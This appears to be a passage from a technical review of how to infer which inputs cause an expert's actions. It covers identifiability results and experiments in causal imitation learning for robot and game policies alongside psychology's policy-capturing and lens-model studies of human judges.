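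Proposition 1 states that, under conditions discussed below, every model that fits makes each action dimension depend on at least as many latent variables as that dimension truly does. Theorem 1 adds a sparsity constraint, which requires the number of dependencies across all action dimensions to be no larger than the true total. The fitted pattern of dependencies then matches the true one, up to the order of the variables. By Theorem 2, the latent variables the fitted policy uses are an invertible function of the true causes alone.

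The proof compares the true model with a fitted one. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the true latent variables, and let Ĵ be the corresponding matrix for the fitted latent variables.

1. Both models produce the same actions, so the chain rule gives Ĵ = JP, where P contains the derivatives of the true latent variables with respect to the fitted ones.
2. P is invertible. It is therefore possible to pair each true latent variable with a different fitted one that influences it.
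3. If an action dimension depends on a true latent variable, it also depends on that variable's partner, unless several contributions cancel. The partners are all different, so the fitted model has at least as many dependencies as the true one. This is Proposition 1.
4. If the total is no larger than the true total, only the partners of true causes can enter the fitted policy. The true causes then depend on no other fitted variables, since those would have entered the policy through them.
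5. The two groups are the same size and P is invertible, so each group determines the other.

In the tablecloth example, the description in terms of s has one dependency and the description in terms of u has two, so the constraint rules out u. It still allows a description with s₁ and s₁ + s₂, in which the first variable drives the action and the second contains information about both objects. The mixing in the second variable is harmless because the policy never uses that variable.

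The theorems identify the causes only as a group. If the true causes are the positions of two blocks, the model may use their sum and difference, or a more complicated mixture. Cheng and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. An analyst would still have to work out what the learned numbers represent.

### What the conditions exclude

One condition is again full coverage, meaning that the latent variables, including the nuisance variables, must have positive density over the whole n-dimensional space. The tablecloth may be correlated with the blocks, as Cheng and colleagues stress, but no latent variable may determine another. Demonstrations at a single table height fail this condition if height above the floor and height above the table are separate latent variables. Even the stacking example is hard to reconcile with full coverage, since two solid blocks can't occupy the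 same place and "the gripper is holding a block" is either true or false.

Because f is invertible, the image must contain everything the expert uses. This condition fails if the expert relies on a block hidden behind the gripper or on the sound of a siren. The policy must also be smooth, which excludes a driver whose only choice is whether to brake.

The proof also requires the models it compares to give the same action for the same scene and noise, which is stronger than requiring the same distribution of actions. For example, the expert with the XOR policy and the one who tosses a coin have the same action probabilities but respond differently to the same toss. The theorems don't cover smooth versions of such pairs.

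The condition most likely to fail in robotics is Cheng and colleagues' span condition. If an action dimension has k causes, there must be k states at which the vectors of its derivatives with respect to those causes are linearly independent. Their counterexample is a = s₁ + s₂, where the derivatives are (1, 1) in every state. A model could use the sum as a single latent variable and have one dependency where the truth has two, which breaks Proposition 1. Reaching for an object often has this form. A controller that moves the gripper by a fixed fraction of its distance from the block depends on the two positions only through their difference, so the sparsest model would keep that difference and lose the separate positions.

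The proof also assumes that dependencies don't cancel in the product JP. The exact condition requires a fixed matrix that has the same pattern of zeros as P and introduces no dependency missing from Ĵ at the states used for the span condition. Cheng and colleagues regard violations as coincidences of measure zero, much as others defend faithfulness. An analyst can't check the condition because it involves the true policy and latent variables.

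The sparsity constraint uses the true number of dependencies, which nobody knows in advance. If Proposition 1 holds for every competing model, an analyst can instead look for the sparsest model that fits, since no model that fits has fewer dependencies than the true number. With finite data, though, the analyst has to trade fit against sparsity by choosing the strength of a penalty. The resulting model will keep nuisance variables if the penalty is too weak and discard causes if it is too strong.

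### The simulation and the robots

Cheng and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with 20 latent variables, 4 of which drove an 8-dimensional action. The network's input was 100 noisy measurements. The researchers kept the four learned variables with the largest weights in the policy and measured how much of the variation in the true causes a linear function of those variables could explain.

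| Learned variables | Share of variation in the causes recovered |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.996 |
| Four chosen with the sparsity penalty | 0.996 |
| Four chosen without the penalty | 0.988 |
| Four chosen at random | 0.549 |

The four variables chosen with the penalty also contained almost no information about the nuisance variables beyond what the true causes give. Setting these four to zero multiplied the policy's error by about 55. Setting the other sixteen to zero multiplied it by 1.7 on average, so the fitted policy still used them somewhat.

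This is a successful recovery, but a weak test of the theorems. In the simulator, each action dimension is a fixed linear mixture of the four causes, apart from an overall scale that varies. Its derivatives therefore always point in the same direction, and the span condition fails. Another model also has fewer dependencies than the true policy, which has 8 × 4 = 32. If four of the action mixtures serve as the latent variables, four action dimensions depend on one latent variable each and the other four depend on all four, for a total of 20 dependencies.

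The method can still recover the group of causes because eight different mixtures of four numbers generally determine all four, so a model that predicts the average action from only four variables must have captured the causes. The simulator also gave each latent variable its own five measurements, whereas in a camera image one object can hide another. The researchers also told the method to keep four variables, the true number.

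The version for real images adds a sparse path to Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's world action model. The network divides images into tokens, each a list of numbers representing part of the picture. The new path scores the tokens for each action, and a penalty pushes the weight onto the 32 highest-scoring ones. On 17 simulated household tasks, average success rose from 24 to 43 percent, with gains on 13 tasks. The comparison model had neither the new path nor the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much sparsity contributed.

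The original path from the full image to the action also remained in place, so Cheng and colleagues ran a further test on the four tasks with the highest success rates. They cut off part of the visual input without retraining. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Full input | Selected tokens only | Equally many random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object from sink to counter | 74 | 63 | 28 |
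| Move an object from toaster to counter | 72 | 61 | 21 |
| Open a drawer | 70 | 59 | 33 |
| Open the head of a stand mixer | 69 | 58 | 16 |
| Average | 71.3 | 60.3 | 24.5 |

The selected tokens contain much of what this policy needs on its best tasks, but the loss of 11 points shows that the policy also uses the rest of the image. Both findings come from experiments on the clone, so they don't show what the demonstrator was looking at. A policy could do well with tokens that show the edge of the sink even if the demonstrator watched only the object.

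A token is also not the same thing as an object. In most of the frames that Cheng and colleagues show, the weight falls on the object being moved and its target, but in some it spreads to the robot arm and the wall. *Where To Look?* (2026) finds that in models that answer questions about images, a token can strongly affect the answer without lying on the relevant object. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) defines walls, reflections and distracting objects as nuisance regions in advance, then tests whether a trained policy relies on them, without inferring what caused the expert's actions.

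To test whether sparse selection recovers a demonstrator's causes, researchers would need a demonstrator whose inputs they know. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained simulated robot arms on camera images, using demonstrations from a script with access to the true state of the scene. Researchers could check which quantities such a script uses, add an object whose position usually matches one of them, and see whether the method selects the original quantity or the new object's position.

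## Inferring which cues human experts use from records of their judgments

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied human experts whose inputs they know. They write a set of cases, each described by the same few facts, or cues, and ask an expert to judge them all. They then fit a regression that predicts the judgments from the cues, and interpret the fitted weights as the expert's policy.

According to the Brunswik Society (2022), the names "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis" both come from work connected with Lackland Air Force Base in the early 1960s, but the practice is older. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond in which 10 clinical psychologists judged the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their Rorschach inkblot tests. The median correlation between a psychologist's judgments and the patients' scores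 on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, sets out the basic model as

J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_kX_k,

where J is the judgment and the X's are the cues. If the expert does add up the cues in this way, with some independent noise, and no cue is an exact combination of the others, a cue has a weight of zero exactly when it adds nothing to the rest. The regression is then a full-conditional test for linear policies. Written cases also remove the problem of unrecorded information about the case, because the expert sees only what is on the page.

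One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated them again several days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.876. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated at 0.948 with the judgments, which is as high as the judge's consistency allows. For a second judge, the weighted sum left about 18 percent of the consistent variation unexplained.

### Predicting a judge without describing one

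Hoffman warned that even a model that predicted judgments perfectly would not reveal the mental process behind them. If J = X + Y fits a judge's judgments perfectly and the sum is never negative, J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) fits them perfectly too, because the two formulas give the same number. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures.

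Both formulas in this example depend on X and Y, so the causes are the same in both, and the only ambiguity is how the judge computes the answer. The warning matters more for finding causes when cues are correlated, because formulas that use different cues can then predict the judge's answers almost equally well.

Hoffman also describes a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained the method at length. Some scales supposedly counted only in pairs, and only when both scores were extreme. A model built from this explanation had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but concedes that the evidence comes from one person. A weighted sum can also fit well when a policy has exceptions, if they rarely apply.

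### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted to study the judge and the environment together. In his lens model, the judge infers an outcome that can't be observed directly, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues related to it. An analyst fits one regression to predict the outcome from the cues and another to predict the judgment from the same cues.

Hammond, Hursch and Todd published an equation for this model in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker gave it its usual form in the same year:

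r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²).

The correlation between judgment and outcome is the sum of two terms, one from the parts that the cues predict and one from the remainders. To derive this, we scale the judgment and the outcome to have variance 1 and fit a least-squares regression of each on the cues. Each splits into a prediction, with standard deviation R, and a remainder, with standard deviation √(1 − R²). The remainders are uncorrelated with every cue, so neither correlates with either prediction, and only the two terms are left.

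Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Correlation between judgment and outcome | 0.55 |
| G | Correlation between the two regressions' predictions | 0.81 |
| R_e | How well the cues predict the outcome | 0.79 |
| R_s | How well the cues predict the judgment | 0.80 |
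| C | Correlation between the two remainders | 0.05 |

These figures come from the working paper. The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also finds that judgment is fairly accurate on average. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses didn't properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

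A judge can have a high G without using the right cues. Suppose two cues have a correlation of 0.99, the outcome depends only on the first, and the judge uses only the second. G is then 0.99. With a mean R_s of 0.80, weighted sums account for about 64 percent of the variation in judgments. The rest could come from noise, a policy that isn't a weighted sum, or cues that the researchers left out.

C can help separate these explanations. If the judge's remainder is pure noise, it can't correlate with the outcome's remainder, so a positive C suggests that the judge uses recorded cues in a nonlinear way or knows something the researchers didn't record. Mean C was 0.03 when researchers supplied the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work them out themselves. It was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Regressions are therefore more likely to leave out something the judge knows when the judge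 is an expert.

A regression fitted to a judge's judgments can predict the outcome better than the judge does. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the judges' average accuracy was 0.55, while the average for the models of those judges was 0.64. The main reason is that the model applies the same weights every time. *Man vs Model of Man* reports that the model kept its advantage even when researchers fitted it to a small set of cases and compared it with the judge on new ones. However, the model's accuracy about the outcome is not evidence that its weights describe the judge.

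### Two correlated cues

Correlated cues also make the weights less certain. Suppose a judge rates 100 people by their school grade, X₁, and ignores their father's IQ, X₂, so the judgment is J = X₁ + ε. Both cues and the noise ε have standard deviation 1. The standard error of each weight is 1/√(100(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between the cues.

| Correlation between cues | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of their sum | Cases needed to bring each weight's error to 0.1 |
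|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 5,025 |

The expert's true weights on the two cues are 1 and 0. If the cues have a correlation of 0.99, a regression on one sample of 100 judgments could easily estimate the weights as 0.3 and 0.7, and a regression on another sample could give 1.6 and −0.6. Both pairs sum to about 1, so the two regressions predict new cases with the same correlation about equally well. If the correlation were exactly 1, no sample would be large enough to separate the two weights.

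Hoffman tried to make regression weights easier to interpret by converting them to relative weights. Each regression weight is multiplied by the cue's correlation with the judgment, and the products are scaled to add up to 1. A cue that doesn't correlate with the judgment gets a relative weight of zero. In Hoffman's example, the first cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgment, the second has none, and the correlation between the two cues is 0.707. The regression weights are 0.8 and −0.566, but the relative weights are 1 and 0.

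This correction can hide a real cause. A doctor who subtracts a patient's weight from a blood reading produces exactly these correlations if weight and the deviation unrelated to it vary equally and the dose is noisy enough. Hoffman's relative weights would leave out the patient's weight, even though the doctor uses it every time. Hoffman worried that the second cue could get a weight of −0.566 even if the judge never saw it. This could happen if a doctor measured the deviation with an unrecorded test. When the researcher controls everything the judge sees, the ordinary regression weight is the better guide.

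### Real cases or constructed ones

Researchers can avoid correlated cues by inventing the cases. In a factorial design, they present every combination of cue levels equally often, so the cues are uncorrelated. This is an intervention, because the researchers set the cues themselves. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of cues, and 13 cues with two levels each already have 8,192 combinations. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues studied 13 cues for prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs, and each doctor rated 130 cases. That is too few to cover every combination, so an analyst still has to assume something about how the cues combine, for example that they form a weighted sum.

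Brunswik opposed breaking up natural correlations. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain his alternative, representative design, in which researchers sample cases from the expert's normal surroundings. In 1944 Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student for four weeks, stop her at random moments, and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, which produced 180 situations. He proposed using partial correlation to separate the variables afterwards, but that works only if the sample includes enough cases in which the usual correlations don't hold.

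His objection to factorial cases is still serious. The definition of a cause assumes that an intervention changes the expert's inputs but not the policy, but a judge who reads about an impossible defendant may stop applying the usual rule. Factorial cases may also prevent experts from substituting one cue for another, as a bail judge might by considering a defendant's age when community ties are unknown. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a regression with fixed weights can't capture this substitution even in natural cases.

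Brunswik's followers often used the designs he criticised. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies, 74 of them in Brunswik's tradition. Of those 74 studies, 32 used real cases and 42 used invented ones. Among the studies with invented cases, 33 used factorial designs and only 3 reproduced the natural properties of the task. None of those 33 removed unrealistic combinations.

### Policies inferred from records of practice

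Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies from natural and artificial cases. Five used court files, observations or recordings of actual decisions, which resemble the demonstrations in an imitation problem.

| Decision | Invented cases | Records of practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting bail (1975) | 18 judges, 8 cases each | 105 hearings before 5 of the judges | Three significant cues in invented cases, one in real hearings |
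| Turning left at a junction (1977) | 20 students, 20 cases each | 2,350 observations of 2,058 drivers | Some agreement, but differences in how cues were weighted and combined |
| Sentencing (reported in 1980) | 72 cases | 800 court cases | More cues in invented cases, more interactions in real ones |
| Awarding pay rises (1992) | 19 arbitrators, 32 cases each | 208 past disputes | Two of four shared cues significant in both, with the same order of weights |
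| Assessing patients (1994) | 28 family doctors, 50 cases each | 90 videotaped consultations | No significant difference in weights |

The bail result could mean that judges consider fewer cues in court than on paper. But judges could also use the same policy in both settings, with fewer cues reaching significance in court because correlated cues give larger standard errors and 105 hearings is a small sample. Counting significant cues can't distinguish these explanations. The second explanation fits the extra interactions in real sentencing less well, because correlated cues usually make interactions harder to detect.

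The number of significant cues can be weak evidence of how many cues an expert uses. In one study, seven livestock experts rated 64 pigs described on paper by 11 cues, and 9 to 11 cues were significant for each expert. When the same experts rated photographs of pigs, fewer than three cues were significant. However, there were only eight photographs, too few to determine 11 weights.

In another of the nine studies, 62 business students rated cars whose features were uncorrelated, then the same cars with plausibly correlated features. Two features had significantly different weights in the two conditions. The two sets of weights still predicted the students' ratings of further cars equally well, so checking predictions on held-out cases would not have shown which weights were right.

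Unlike experts judging written cases, experts in practice can also use information that was never recorded. Fitting a more flexible model to the same records doesn't solve this problem.

### Asking the experts

Human experts can also say which cues they use. Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. A weighted sum described the first of the two judges of intelligence almost perfectly, but that judge's points differed clearly from the fitted weights on three of the nine cues. The second judge's points closely matched the fitted weights. Reviews that Dhami and colleagues cite generally find that experts' accounts differ from their fitted policies, and that a few cues are enough to describe most policies.

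Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that older studies underestimated people's insight into their own choices by assuming that everyone uses a full weighted sum. In their own studies, where ordinary people chose between homes or films, only 40 percent did. Each participant made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes, then reported the weights and method they had used. The researchers fitted several kinds of model to the choices, including simple rules that consider only one attribute.

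The weights that participants reported giving to attributes had average correlations with the weights fitted to their choices of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Around half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were also more accurate about their own choices than observers who had seen all of those choices, so their reports probably contain information that the choices alone do not. The correlation may be lower for films because the study used viewers' ratings of real films, where good plots and good dialogue probably go together, which makes their weights hard to estimate separately. In the home studies, the researchers controlled the features.

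Insight may also depend on the kind of decision. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the average correlation between fitted weights and stated importance was only 0.39. Weights that parents stated directly would have led to a different choice in 16 percent of 2,828 cases. The fitted weights are estimates too, so a mismatch like this doesn't show which set of weights is wrong.

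What experts say can reveal differences between them that a pooled regression hides. In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) had 20 family doctors think aloud as they received information about six patients in stages. Smoking counted in favour of drug treatment for some doctors and against it for others. In a regression on everyone's decisions, these opposite effects could cancel out, even if every doctor used smoking as a cue. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* reports another such difference. A fairly large subgroup of doctors did not take coronary heart disease into account in their judgments, contrary to guidelines.

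### Where the expert looks

Eye tracking, which records where a person is looking, gives evidence about which cues they use without changing the cues. If a dashboard alert is on whenever a pedestrian is present, and only then, the driving log can't show which of the two the driver uses. But if an eye tracker shows that the driver never looked at the alert, the analyst has a reason to drop it as a candidate, which leaves the pedestrian.

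The inference requires that the driver had no other way to notice the alert, such as seeing a bright light out of the corner of the eye, hearing a chime, or remembering a reading from a minute ago. The inference also applies only to the situations in the record. For example, a driver who checks the temperature gauge only when the oil lamp is lit may go a year without looking at the gauge.

Looking at a cue doesn't prove that the expert uses it. One driver may glance at an alert out of habit but brake only for what is on the road, while another glances at it just as often and brakes in response to it. When the alert is always right, their eye movements and braking can be identical.

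Gaze is more informative when the expert looks at a cue only some of the time. Suppose the driver who pulls over for unrecorded sirens only sometimes looks at the nearby cars. Pulling over would still correlate with the behaviour of those cars when the driver hadn't seen them. Watching the cars can't explain that correlation, so it would be evidence of a hidden common cause.

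## What a few interventions add

If a dashboard alert is on in the log exactly when a pedestrian is present, sixteen policies fit the log, and recording more driving of the same kind won't reduce that number. An experimenter can halve it by disconnecting the alert and moving a dummy pedestrian in front of the moving car. If the driver brakes, the pedestrian is a cause of the braking, because in the log the driver kept going when the alert was off and the road was empty. If the driver doesn't brake, the alert is a cause of the braking in the log, because there the driver braked in the same scene with the alert on.

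Either answer shows that one variable is a cause and leaves eight possible policies, seven of which use both variables. To rule out the other variable, the experimenter has to try the three remaining combinations missing from the log.

### Finding a cause is cheaper than ruling one out

Suppose an expert sees twenty yes-or-no variables, makes no random errors and will respond to any combination an experimenter sets up. The experimenter starts with two logged states in which the expert acted differently. These may differ in all twenty variables. The experimenter creates a new state by changing half of the differing variables in the first state to their values in the second, then observes the expert's action. That action must differ from the action in at least one of the original states. The experimenter pairs the new state with that original state, which leaves about half as many differing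 variables, and repeats the process. After at most five queries, the pair differs in a single variable, which is a cause. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) uses this binary search, which takes at most log₂ n queries, rounded up, for n variables.

Ruling out the other variables takes many more queries. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) studies rules that depend on at most d of n yes-or-no variables. If the queries omit some combination of values for d variables, an expert who never brakes gives the same answers as one who brakes only in that combination. The queries therefore have to include every combination of values for every group of d variables.

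Random states do this fairly efficiently. For twenty variables and at most three causes, a calculation from Bshouty and Costa's argument shows that 91 random states include all the required combinations with at least 95 percent probability. Up to three binary searches then find the causes in at most 15 more queries, so 106 queries can replace a table of 1,048,576 states. These queries would also reveal the driver who checks the temperature gauge only when the oil lamp is lit, because the lamp is lit in about half of the random states. This reduction depends on knowing that there are at most three causes, and a driver who sometimes errs would have to answer many of the queries more than once.

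### Why the expert's responses determine the graph

De Haan and colleagues prove that an expert's responses to interventions determine the causes of its actions. Their Proposition 1 compares the expert's true causal model with a learner's model, which may differ in which state variables have arrows into the action. If both models are faithful and give the same Pr(A | do(X = x)) for every state x, their graphs are the same.

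1. Setting the state from outside cuts every arrow into the state variables and leaves the arrows from them to the action.
2. In the graph that remains, X_i has no connection to the action unless it has an arrow into it. By faithfulness, X_i is therefore independent of the action exactly when that arrow is missing.
3. Both models give the same response probabilities, so they have the same independences and the same arrows.

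Faithfulness is a stronger assumption than necessary here. Two signals that matter only together can violate it, but a table of the expert's responses to all four combinations of their values still shows that both matter. When S is defined by changes in the action's distribution, the complete table identifies S directly.

The phrase "every state" makes the proposition demanding. Under the assumptions that make observing a state as good as setting it, demonstrations already supply a row for every state they cover, so the analyst needs interventions only for the missing rows.

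When the expert uses unrecorded information, interventions also correct rows that the record gets wrong, as they would for the driver who listens for sirens. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore recommends that the imitator copy the action the expert would take most often if someone set the state, rather than the action that most often accompanies that state in the record.

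### The two searches of 2019

In de Haan and colleagues' masked network, each mask gives one candidate policy. They searched for the right mask rather than trying to fill in the whole table. They used one of two search methods, the first of which was to query the expert.

1. Run the candidate policies and store the states they reach.
2. Score each state by how much the policies' action probabilities differ there from those of the mixture of all the policies.
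3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest scores.
4. Look for the mask whose policy best matches the answers.

The clone's own driving is a good guide to which states to ask the driver about. A clone that brakes when the brake light is on soon reaches states where a pedestrian is in the way and the light is off, which are very rare in the driver's own record. Braking for pedestrians and braking for the light lead to different actions in those states, so the driver's answer shows which rule the driver follows.

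The second search doesn't need the expert. It runs one candidate policy per episode, records the total reward, and gradually shifts towards masks with higher rewards. Both searches use linear regression to fit one weight per variable, so Hopper's 14 variables need 14 weights instead of separate scores for 16,384 masks. This assumes that adding a variable changes the score by the same amount regardless of which other variables the mask includes.

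In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward took tens of episodes to select the true causes and exclude the previous action. On Hopper, GAIL, which trains a clone in the environment until a classifier can't distinguish its runs from the expert's, took about 1,500 episodes to reach the same reward. GAIL did about equally well with and without the previous action in its input, so a learner with enough practice in the environment can avoid causal confusion without identifying what the expert used.

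Querying the expert also led to the true causes in both tasks. De Haan and colleagues compared this search with DAgger, which repeatedly runs the clone, asks the expert for the right action in each state the clone reaches, and retrains the clone on the answers. DAgger needed hundreds of answers to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Starting the search from the passive estimate made little difference, so nearly all of the success came from the interventions.

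For the Atari games, a network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The search by reward improved the clones in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched clones trained on images without the previous action. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues gave random values to the numbers that the mask had excluded and drew the resulting images. The digit showing the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were. Querying the expert didn't work on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

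The rotation that mixed MountainCar's three variables also hurt the search by reward, though less than it hurt the search by expert queries, which lost 25 points. After 30 episodes, the average reward was −137 with the original variables and −145 with the mixed ones. That gap is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it.

A larger test on images was less encouraging. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) added the previous action to the images of 27 Atari games and gave each clone a single frame. They scored play on a scale from 0 percent for random play to 100 percent for a human. Plain cloning averaged 73.2 percent, and de Haan and colleagues' method without its search averaged 71.7. Adding the search improved the results only slightly. Park and colleagues suspect that the compressed images didn't separate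 the variables properly. Their own method, which hides random groups of similar-looking image regions during training, averaged 105.6 percent, but they acknowledge that it doesn't try to find the causes.

Since then, researchers have mostly repaired one kind of failure at a time. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several of these repairs, none shown to work on any other kind of failure. It describes querying the expert during training as the general but resource-intensive remedy.

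### Randomising only the starting state

An experimenter who can't interrupt an expert may still be able to choose where each demonstration begins. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, draw the starting state at random, let the expert act as usual, and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from a clone. They distinguish the true state, such as the angle of a pole, from the features that a network extracts from camera images. For each feature, they make two checks with every variable in the true state:

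- whether the variable's starting value is statistically dependent on the feature's starting value
- whether the variable's starting value is statistically dependent on any of the expert's first H actions, where H is the longest time the expert takes to react.

If no state variable passes both checks, the method masks the feature. Each demonstration contributes one starting state, so the samples are independent, unlike successive frames of a driving log.

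If a simulator's random seed determines both whether a pedestrian is there at the start and whether the brake light is on, the light correlates with the pedestrian, who affects the braking, so the checks keep the light. If the experimenter instead uses a separate coin toss to decide whether the pedestrian is there, the light no longer correlates with anything in the starting state, and the checks mask it. Proposition 3 proves this for any feature whose starting value comes only from the seed, provided the seed would otherwise also set a state variable that influences the actions.

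Theorem 1 gives the guarantee against masking a true cause. With enough demonstrations and a starting distribution that gives every state positive density, the method almost surely keeps every feature that influences the expert. The guarantee requires a faithful causal graph and four further assumptions:

- The causal graph is the same at every time step.
- The expert uses only features that derive from the true state.
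- An expert who reacts to a feature does so within H steps.
- The probability distributions have bounded densities and change continuously under interventions.

Faithfulness matters here because effects can cancel, as they do in the doctor's example. Randomising the patient's weight and the unrelated deviation in the blood reading at the start would leave the dose independent of weight. The deviation affects the dose but is independent of the scale's reading. No state variable therefore passes both checks for the scale's reading, so the method masks that reading, although the doctor uses it for every patient.

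The method also depends heavily on the second assumption, because neither check compares the feature with the action. If a nervous learner really did brake in response to a randomly lit bulb, the method would still mask the bulb, and only the assumption rules out such a learner. The full-conditional test is more direct. When the starting state and the bulb both vary at random, the first steps of the demonstrations have the coverage this test needs, and it would accept the bulb as a cause of this learner's braking.

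The method can also keep a nuisance feature, such as an alert triggered by pedestrians. The driver also brakes for pedestrians, so the checks keep the alert whether or not the driver looks at it. The full-conditional test, by contrast, accepts no false causes but can miss true ones. When the assumptions of both methods hold, every feature the full-conditional test accepts is a cause, and no feature the checks mask is a cause.

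Pfrommer and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks with a nuisance cue in the corner of the image. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the colour of a square showed the previous force on the cart. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target, the position of a red dot showed the previous two torques. The first step had no previous action, so they drew its cue at random, as Proposition 3 requires. From 1,000 expert runs of CartPole, the method correctly masked the one feature that held the square's colour.

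In both tasks, the masked clone did much better than the plain clone. In CartPole it came close to a clone trained on images with the cue painted over, but in Reacher it fell short of that clone. The paper attributes the shortfall to features that still mixed the cue with other information.

### A mask for a robot's camera image

Chen and colleagues applied the search by reward to their simulated robot arms. Their method, *Causal-ACT*, adds a mask over image features to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a network that predicts the next 100 movements at once. The right arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left arm. The training demonstrations had six other cubes in the scene, always with the same colours and in the same places. The table gives success rates in tests without these extra cubes, averaged over three training runs with 50 trials each.

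| Version | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Transferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| *Causal-ACT*, mask from the search | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| *Causal-ACT*, random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| *Causal-ACT*, all features | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ACT trained with one to six varied cubes, best setting | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With the extra cubes in place, ACT transferred the cube in 89 percent of trials and *Causal-ACT* in 96 percent. (The paper's text gives *Causal-ACT*'s success rate without them as 0.88, but its table shows that this is the rate for touching the cube.)

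Training with random masks accounts for a good part of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.82, since a random mask already reaches 0.48. Training kept each of the 153,600 features with probability one half, so the network was practically never trained on all of them at once. Its near-total failure with all features is therefore not evidence that the extra features are harmful.

The search can't have identified the causes of the expert's actions, because it used 50 episodes, and a regression with 153,600 weights and 50 rewards has infinitely many solutions that fit perfectly. And if those episodes included the six cubes, a mask that relied on the cubes would have earned no less reward than one that ignored them.

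Chen and colleagues argue that the variables don't need to be disentangled, by which they mean independent of one another given the previous action. They prove that the equation for the action stays well defined as long as the action doesn't directly cause itself. That is correct, but masking also requires features that don't mix causes with nuisance variables. In the rotated version of MountainCar, the action doesn't directly cause itself, so the proof applies, yet no mask can remove the previous action.

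### Inputs that earn reward

A search by reward looks for inputs that make a clone perform well. In MountainCar and Hopper, those inputs were the causes of the expert's actions, because the expert was good at the task and relying on the previous action made a clone worse. In other cases, the inputs that earn the most reward can differ from the expert's causes. Suppose a driver slows down at every church out of habit. A clone that ignores churches arrives sooner and gets more reward, so the search drops a real cause of the driver's actions. Or suppose the driver watches the road, but the car's radar detects pedestrians more reliably than its camera does. The search may choose the radar, which the driver never sees.

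Running policies in an environment won't separate two variables that always agree there. A clone that follows an accurate pedestrian alert gets the same reward as one that follows the pedestrian. Asking the expert about the states that clones reach doesn't help either, because the alert is accurate in those states too. Both of de Haan and colleagues' searches intervene on the clone's actions and let the environment produce the next state. That is enough for the brake light, which depends on those actions, but separating the alert from the pedestrian requires someone to intervene on the alert itself by unplugging it.

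### Discovery from interventions alone

Experiments can also mislead an analyst when effects cancel. If an experimenter changed the patient's weight, the doctor's correction would keep the dose the same. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) replaces faithfulness with a condition that allows such cancellations. When an arrow is the only causal route from one variable to another, intervening on the first must change the distribution of the second. This must also hold when the other routes have been cut by interventions that hold other variables fixed. In the doctor's case, the dose changes if the experimenter changes the weight while holding the blood reading fixed.

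The algorithm first intervenes on each variable alone and records which others change. This shows which variables influence which others, directly or indirectly. Then, for each possible arrow, it holds the other possible parents fixed and intervenes again, deleting the arrow if nothing changes. The number of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables.

The weaker condition rules out far fewer systems. For linear systems with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a near-violation occurs only if an individual arrow's weight is smaller than λ in absolute value. With ten arrows and λ = 0.01, this has at most a 10 percent probability. Uhler and colleagues found near-violations of ordinary faithfulness in about 90 percent of random graphs of roughly that size.

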